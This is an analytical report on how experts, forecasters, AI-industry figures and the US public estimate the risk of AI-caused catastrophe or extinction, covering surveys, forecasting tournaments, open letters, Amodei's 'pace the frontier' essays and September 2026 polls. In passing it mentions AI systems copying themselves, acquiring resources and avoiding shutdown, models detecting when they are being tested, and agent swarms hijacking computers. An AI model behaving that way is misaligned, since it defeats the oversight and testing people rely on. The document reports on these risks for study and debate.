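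Wording matters even more for dates. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the answers are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand why. If specialists' dates for a technology they work on depend this much on phrasing, their estimates of the chance of extinction probably do too.

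### What forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict important events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new set of questions about once a month. The respondents to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, people in industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks. Superforecasters are people who have a record of predicting near-term events unusually accurately, and most have no special training in AI.

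The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

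The panel also gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts:

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
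|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people can give very different overall estimates just because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. In a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. Forecasters who doubted that a disaster would grow so large often expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

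The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The death toll in that question is close to the threshold for "catastrophic risk" in the June 2026 draft bill in Congress. A legislator could therefore take the panel's forecasts as support for such a bill while accepting its low estimate for a global catastrophe.

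*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures that look far more alarming. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five.

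The Delphi study's threshold for "catastrophic" explains much of the contrast with LEAP. The term could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the list of risks included environmental harm and unemployment, so a costly recession could qualify. The researchers warn in MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against adding up the 18 probabilities, because the categories overlap. The participants also specialised in assessing AI risks, a career more likely to attract people who think the risks are large.

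All these researchers and forecasters answered before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers online after it, between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, although almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll is too small to show whether the break-in changed minds, and a "major risk" does not necessarily mean extinction.

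### Two attempts to resolve the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice convened people with opposing views to see whether discussion would bring their estimates closer. The first time was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and had incentives to persuade one another.

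The experts and superforecasters hardly converged, even though each group knew the other's estimates and had read its arguments for months. They disagreed most about AI. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12 percent, while the superforecasters' was about 2 percent. For extinction, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

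The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller exercise, an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about the risk and one concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The institute found the concerned group, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

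The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side moved much towards the other. This counts against the idea that people disagree about AI only because they haven't heard the best arguments, but the institute chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement, so they may be harder to persuade than most.

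The more informative part was a search for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about 1 point. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising one could have a bigger effect. But most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs before anyone should believe it.

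The groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Many of the sceptics therefore took the dangers of AI seriously but expected them to develop slowly, which would leave time to respond. Much the same disagreement divides *AI 2027* from *AI as Normal Technology*, and near-term events may do little to settle it.

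### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Severin Field looked for another explanation in how much AI experts know about the case for concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 of them about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and their reactions to common arguments and objections. They fell into two clusters. One group regarded AI as a controllable tool, whose dangers come mainly from its users and which people can redesign or switch off. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that might act against its makers' wishes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) associates the first view with low estimates of existential risk and the second with high ones.

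Many of the experts knew little about the arguments. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the standard explanation of why an AI might seek power. The experts least familiar with the arguments were also the least concerned. Even so, 78 percent of all the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Understanding the arguments may make people worried, as AI-safety advocates can claim, but the causation could easily run the other way, since somebody who finds the topic far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The adversarial collaboration also suggests that ignorance doesn't fully explain scepticism, because its sceptics spent weeks studying the arguments and stayed sceptical. Field's result does weaken the common practice of citing the big surveys as expert opinion on the risk. A researcher who publishes excellent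 work on image recognition may never have thought much about whether AI could overpower humanity, so her estimate may be little better than an educated guess.

### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Many of the figures are answers to different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader existential catastrophe. The figures also cover different periods, as this table shows.

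| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | About 2% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
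| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |

Either of the first two events in the table could happen without the other. A war fought with AI weapons could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge, while people could permanently lose power to AI without anyone dying. So it would be wrong to say that the LEAP experts are five times less worried than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

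Estimates also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's article notes that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or curb dangerous AI. A low estimate from such a forecaster is not an argument against regulation, because the forecaster is assuming that regulation will happen. Someone with the same view of the technology who expects governments to do nothing might give a higher estimate.

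An early question from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later judge that a rapid scenario best described the world in 2030. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first misreported this as the probability of rapid progress, although the experts were predicting how the panel would vote, not whether rapid progress would occur. It corrected the description after critics objected, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

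### Who answers, and what they have at stake

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. Worried researchers might be more likely to respond, or those who find talk of extinction silly might ignore the survey. AI Impacts looked for such bias in the 2023 survey, and the paper's journal version reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This check is useful but limited, because nobody knows how worried the people who didn't respond were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another possibility, that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

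Self-selection can have a very large effect on these estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent before it started, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median among researchers in that survey was 5 percent. The audience's question had slightly different wording and came more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are clearly not representative of any wider group.

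The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the project samples from. This could matter a good deal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical than frontier developers' staff that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Company researchers may know better, since they work with systems that outsiders have not seen. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable research systems to themselves.

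But company researchers also have a financial interest in AI's success. The belief that AI will soon be immensely powerful makes their work seem important and their shares valuable, although the belief that it may kill everyone invites restrictions on their work. Many also joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress. Academics have their own interests, such as research grants and the reputation of methods that large companies have surpassed, and safety researchers would lose funding if the danger proved imaginary. These motives don't show which group is right, but they are a reason to ask for each group's evidence and give less weight to its job titles.

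### Forecasts without a track record

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. One can check a weather forecaster by collecting 100 days on which she gave a 10 percent chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about ten of them. There is no such series for extinction, and people could compare extinction forecasts afterwards only if humanity survived, which would be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If one person gives a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1 percent, they give survival a 95 percent and a 99.9 percent chance, so survival would favour the second forecast by a factor of only about 1.05.

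Shorter-term forecasts can at least show who understands the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters were less worried than experts in the 2022 tournament, but here they expected faster progress. So a low estimate of risk need not come from doubting that AI will improve. Someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become may still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

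Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these figures. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. But there are no comparable past cases of extinction from AI, and no reliable theory of it, so a forecaster's number may be only a guess. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

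They are right that a probability carries no authority by itself, and that a government owes people an explanation when it imposes costly rules. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the risk, even if nobody states it as a number. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists and company founders. They are little help in choosing between 2 percent and 10 percent, so a law that makes sense at only one of those figures needs a better justification.

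## What industry leaders and staff have said in public

Executives and researchers have also stated their views under their own names in open letters, essays and posts. Readers can therefore consider what each person stood to gain or lose by speaking, which they cannot do with anonymous survey answers.

### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bengio, Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed the letter, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who ran companies that would have had to stop, did not. Bengio, a university professor, had no competing product, but Musk had registered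 his own AI company that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Amodei compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause would also have been awkward for Anthropic, which released its first Claude model that same month.

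The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, asked for much less in May 2023. Its one-sentence statement, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hinton signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement named no rule, deadline or company, so signing it did not commit executives to any action. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, noted that belief in AI's immense power, for good or ill, flatters the people who build it.

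### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen published the best-known reply, "Why AI Will Save the World", in June 2023. He borrowed an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle had drawn from Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink ruined lives, and bootleggers welcomed it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen argued that AI's Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while its bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulators approved a few large companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He also counted as bootleggers people who receive salaries or grants for raising the alarm. He warned that bootleggers tend to get what they want because they are better than Baptists at shaping the rules once lawmakers start writing them.

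The analogy is useful for thinking about who might capture a regulator, but not for judging whether the danger is real. Alcohol did ruin lives, even though bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen also has an interest, since his firm invests in the start-ups that licensing rules would hurt most. His later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, includes the line "The techno-capital machine works for us."

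### October 2025

Two years later the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Bannon and Prince Harry all signed. The heads of the leading AI companies did not, including those who had signed the sentence about extinction. Most of the famous signatories had no business that the prohibition would close, so they probably had no commercial motive, but they also had little to lose by signing.

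In the same month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He called AI a "real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine, and said he was hopeful about it and deeply afraid. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

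Clark argued that people should be afraid of a technology its own makers do not fully understand, and that companies should tell the public what they see. Amodei answered the charge about start-ups a week later, noting that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Sacks, who was attacking Anthropic, had made his career investing in young technology companies, and Anthropic was selling its products to the government he advised on AI.

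### The employees' letter

Until July 2026, the most prominent warnings came from company heads, academics and people who had left the industry. On 28 July, more than a thousand current employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Clark and Amodei.

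The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

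The letter asked only for the option to slow down, so people with quite different beliefs could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must slow "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would make the possible need for coordination widely known. OpenAI as a company was more guarded. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its view that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

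The signatories stood to lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares. That month, Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as future billionaires or people worth tens of millions. But the letter did not oblige their employers to do anything, and a junior researcher took little risk by signing because chief scientists and a chief executive had also signed.

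### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked there for four months on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and had previously worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A September edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X within about 36 hours.

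Coxon insisted that this fear among AI developers was "not a marketing stunt". He told the news site Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (became his to keep), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. He alleged no specific wrongdoing and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later, while models were already detecting when someone was testing them.

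Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in reply that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Ball recounts that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the figure was "not unreasonable". Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than the median answer of 10 percent in the latest AI Impacts survey, because the survey question had no time limit and also covered disasters that people would survive. Saying this shortly before his employer sold shares to the public took some courage, but he kept his job, and Amodei had been giving similar odds for years.

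Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter in which he cited poets and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that many commentators guessed he was protesting against compromises on safety, although AI was only one of the dangers he mentioned.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

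Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

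Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, so the slowdown depended on its rivals and on governments.

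Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The executives who replied did not all endorse the same thing:

- Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He added the next day that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law.
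- Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay products without slowing the development that worries Amodei.
- Hassabis said the direction was correct though the details needed work, and promoted his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body.
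- Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but said that frontier AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs both closed and open-source models.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports these replies and several hostile ones. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting the market leaders bend competition rules and called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

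The supporters had commercial interests too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that it was winning the race it wanted to slow. Musk profits when Anthropic does well, because his company rents computing capacity to it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts those contracts at up to $120.5 billion by 2029. On the day the essay came out, Altman called it "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026. Waiting may not have been much of a sacrifice, since his finance chief had already told employees that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

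### Are the warnings marketing?

Huang has been the most blunt in calling the warnings marketing. A week before Amodei's essay, he asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" and suggested that AI companies stressed security dangers because they planned to sell security products. A broader version of the argument is that a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is.

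If commercial gain were the main reason for the warnings, companies should issue them around product launches and share sales, emphasise them to investors, and drop them once they cost money. The best evidence for this explanation is the timing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post in the Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay. He published a sequel on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic released products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any statement would have fallen close to one of these events, and the post concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the dates. Amodei was also working on AI risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote.

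Anthropic's message to investors fits less well with the theory that talk of extinction helps sell shares. If the theory were right, Anthropic would have had good reason to stress the danger in its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The prospectus, filed in October, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* calls some of the dangers extraordinary, while noting that companies routinely list many risks. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes existential risk seriously, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down, so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal company.

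The warnings may also be poor advertising. The September *Behind the Curtain* column describes AI companies as panicking because the public already disliked AI, and fearing that both parties would rush to restrict it. Coxon's resignation made this worse for them. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails. So marketing is a poor explanation for why a company's staff would tell the public that its product might kill everyone, though it may explain how the company phrases a claim about a new model's hacking skills.

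### Are they a bid for protection?

The regulatory-capture argument is stronger, because a company can gain from rules even when the public fears its product. If it is right, market leaders will ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.

Amodei's proposals fit this prediction in some respects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on using AI to build its successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), one suggestion is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, can afford these measures far more easily than a company still trying to reach the frontier. A limit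 on everyone's pace could also keep the leading companies ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubts that others will catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI even without such a limit.

Anthropic's position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, raises the same suspicion. In July the company declined to sign an industry letter defending them. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Amodei justifies this by citing the danger of misuse and of authoritarian governments building better models than the United States. The crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and we can't tell from these effects alone which one the company cares about more.

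Other features of the proposals seem out of keeping with a company seeking protection. They would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so they would restrict Anthropic immediately but leave most start-ups unaffected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei opposes using federal law to preempt stricter state laws in most areas, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted a single friendly regulator would normally favor both preemption and weaker liability. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress that autumn was more favorable to preemption than the essay. After the draft leaked, the company said it would change the wording.

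Regulatory capture also cannot explain why most of the people who warn about extinction do so. Hinton and Bengio do not run frontier developers, and a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic as well as its rivals. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who is sponsoring such a ban with Sanders, responded to Amodei's second essay by calling for a law against "AI too powerful for humans to control".

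### Do the dismissals protect investments?

The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. If they were mainly protecting their money, those who would lose most from a slowdown should be the most dismissive, and people without money at stake should be more worried.

Huang and Andreessen have financial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips used to train frontier models, so slower training could reduce its sales, and Andreessen's firm profits when AI start-ups grow. But Altman and Musk also have large financial stakes in rapid AI development, and they endorsed a slowdown, at least in words. Nadella also supported some of Amodei's proposals, although he wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster at the same time.

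The second half of the prediction fails more clearly. Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor are academics whose salaries do not depend on selling AI, and they reject the extinction scenarios for reasons unrelated to share prices. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave low estimates of extinction risk. Financial interest may explain why some dismissals are so heavily publicised, but not why people find the sceptical arguments convincing.

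An investor also cannot easily prove that he sincerely doubts the danger. Andreessen risks his firm's money on fast AI development, which shows that he expects it to be profitable. His investment is weaker evidence of what he thinks about extinction, because if humanity died out he would lose no more than people who had not invested.

### What people gave up

Willingness to give up money is better evidence of sincerity than words alone. At least three people have shown it, none of them to raise a company's value. Coxon lost the Anthropic shares he would have received two months later. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although by his own account he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep them. Marketplace met an engineer named Matthew Khoriaty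 who had turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for an AI-safety fellowship at a third of the pay.

The companies' own sacrifices are harder to judge. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of the company's lead of several months. In November he said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. He argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also promised that when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable.

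The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay was. It still believes there was a delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties. Protecting a model from theft also makes business sense. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

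The same prospectus gives reason to doubt how much the company would sacrifice. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic's business depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals without this. Amodei named this same process as his first reason for slowing down. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but a small one compared with giving up the use of AI to improve AI.

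Anthropic accepted a clearer loss rather than give way on an issue other than extinction. It refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

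Evaluators working inside the companies could replace some of this guesswork. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It reported that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up. This supports the factual claim behind Amodei's first essay, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

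### What remains private

Even a large sacrifice shows only sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. Ball suspects that industry leaders have come to believe their own myth that only their special genius could produce something so dangerous. If he is right, looking for hidden cynicism misses the problem.

A sincere executive and a cynical one may behave in much the same way. Amodei argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that a careful company in the lead can influence others to adopt safer practices. Someone who believes this will build quickly, warn the public and ask for regulation, but so will someone who only wants money and protection from competitors. The two would act differently if a company had to give up its lead permanently, which no frontier developer has yet done.

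An employee's decision not to sign the July letter is also hard to interpret. She may have thought it alarmist or far too weak, or worried about her career. Open letters cannot test Coxon's most striking claim, which was about what his colleagues believe, because they include only people who chose to sign. A confidential survey of everyone who works on frontier models would be a better test, if the companies let their staff answer it.

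## What opinion polls show

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and Amodei published his essay four days later. By the end of the month, four organizations had conducted national polls of Americans about the dangers of AI. Politico found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News and Reuters asked about harm more generally.

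Believing that AI is dangerous, wanting a particular policy and voting on the issue are different things, and most polls measure only the first two. Campaigners on both sides still quote poll figures as conclusive evidence of what the public thinks.

### Four polls from September 2026

The London polling firm Public First conducted Politico's poll, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. The other results come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which carries the Reuters report.

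| Poll | September dates | Adults | Margin (points) | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | The size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | ±2.5 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to the 20th | 1,277 | ±3 | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they do not |
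| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | ±3.5 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Reuters and Quinnipiac both reported 73 percent, but for different questions. The people counted in the Reuters figure worry that AI companies are careless, but they may be thinking of hacking or lost jobs, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

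Politico and Quinnipiac asked about much the same danger and got answers 10 points apart. Some of that gap could be sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the whole population. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. About 95 percent of random samples of that size would give a result within this margin of the true figure. For Politico, p is 0.63 and n is 2,064, so the margin is about 2.1 points. The published margin of 2.2 points assumes an answer of 50 percent, which gives the widest margin.

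The formula gives a margin of about 2.5 points for Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac published a margin of 3.5, probably because it allows for weighting, in which pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population. The margin for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(2.2² + 3.5²), or about 4.1 points. A 10-point gap is more than twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

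The most obvious difference between the two polls is the wording. Politico asked people to judge the size of a risk, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could sensibly call that a low risk and still be somewhat concerned. Opinion could also have shifted in the eleven days between the polls' start dates, and online surveys can attract unusual people in ways the margin of error doesn't reflect.

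### How many people expect a catastrophe

The two polls' results are much closer for the strongest answers. In Politico's poll, 37 percent called the risk significant or almost certain, and in Quinnipiac's, 38 percent were very concerned. The gap comes almost entirely from the milder answers, "moderate" and "somewhat concerned".

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October, found a slightly lower figure. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling, so the poll is better evidence about the whole population than a survey of volunteers. So roughly a third of Americans regard extinction by AI as a serious danger, and about another third will express some worry if the question offers a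 mild enough answer.

Headlines tend to report the larger total. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The summary describes the answers fairly, but 26 of the 63 percentage points come from people who chose "moderate".

People also readily agree that many things might end humanity. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out the human race, but 70 percent said so of nuclear weapons, 62 percent of an act of god and 25 percent of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of respondents said this about aliens, some of the 44 percent were probably not expressing a considered view about AI. The surveys of specialists have a similar weakness, though the researchers who answered them at least work in the field.

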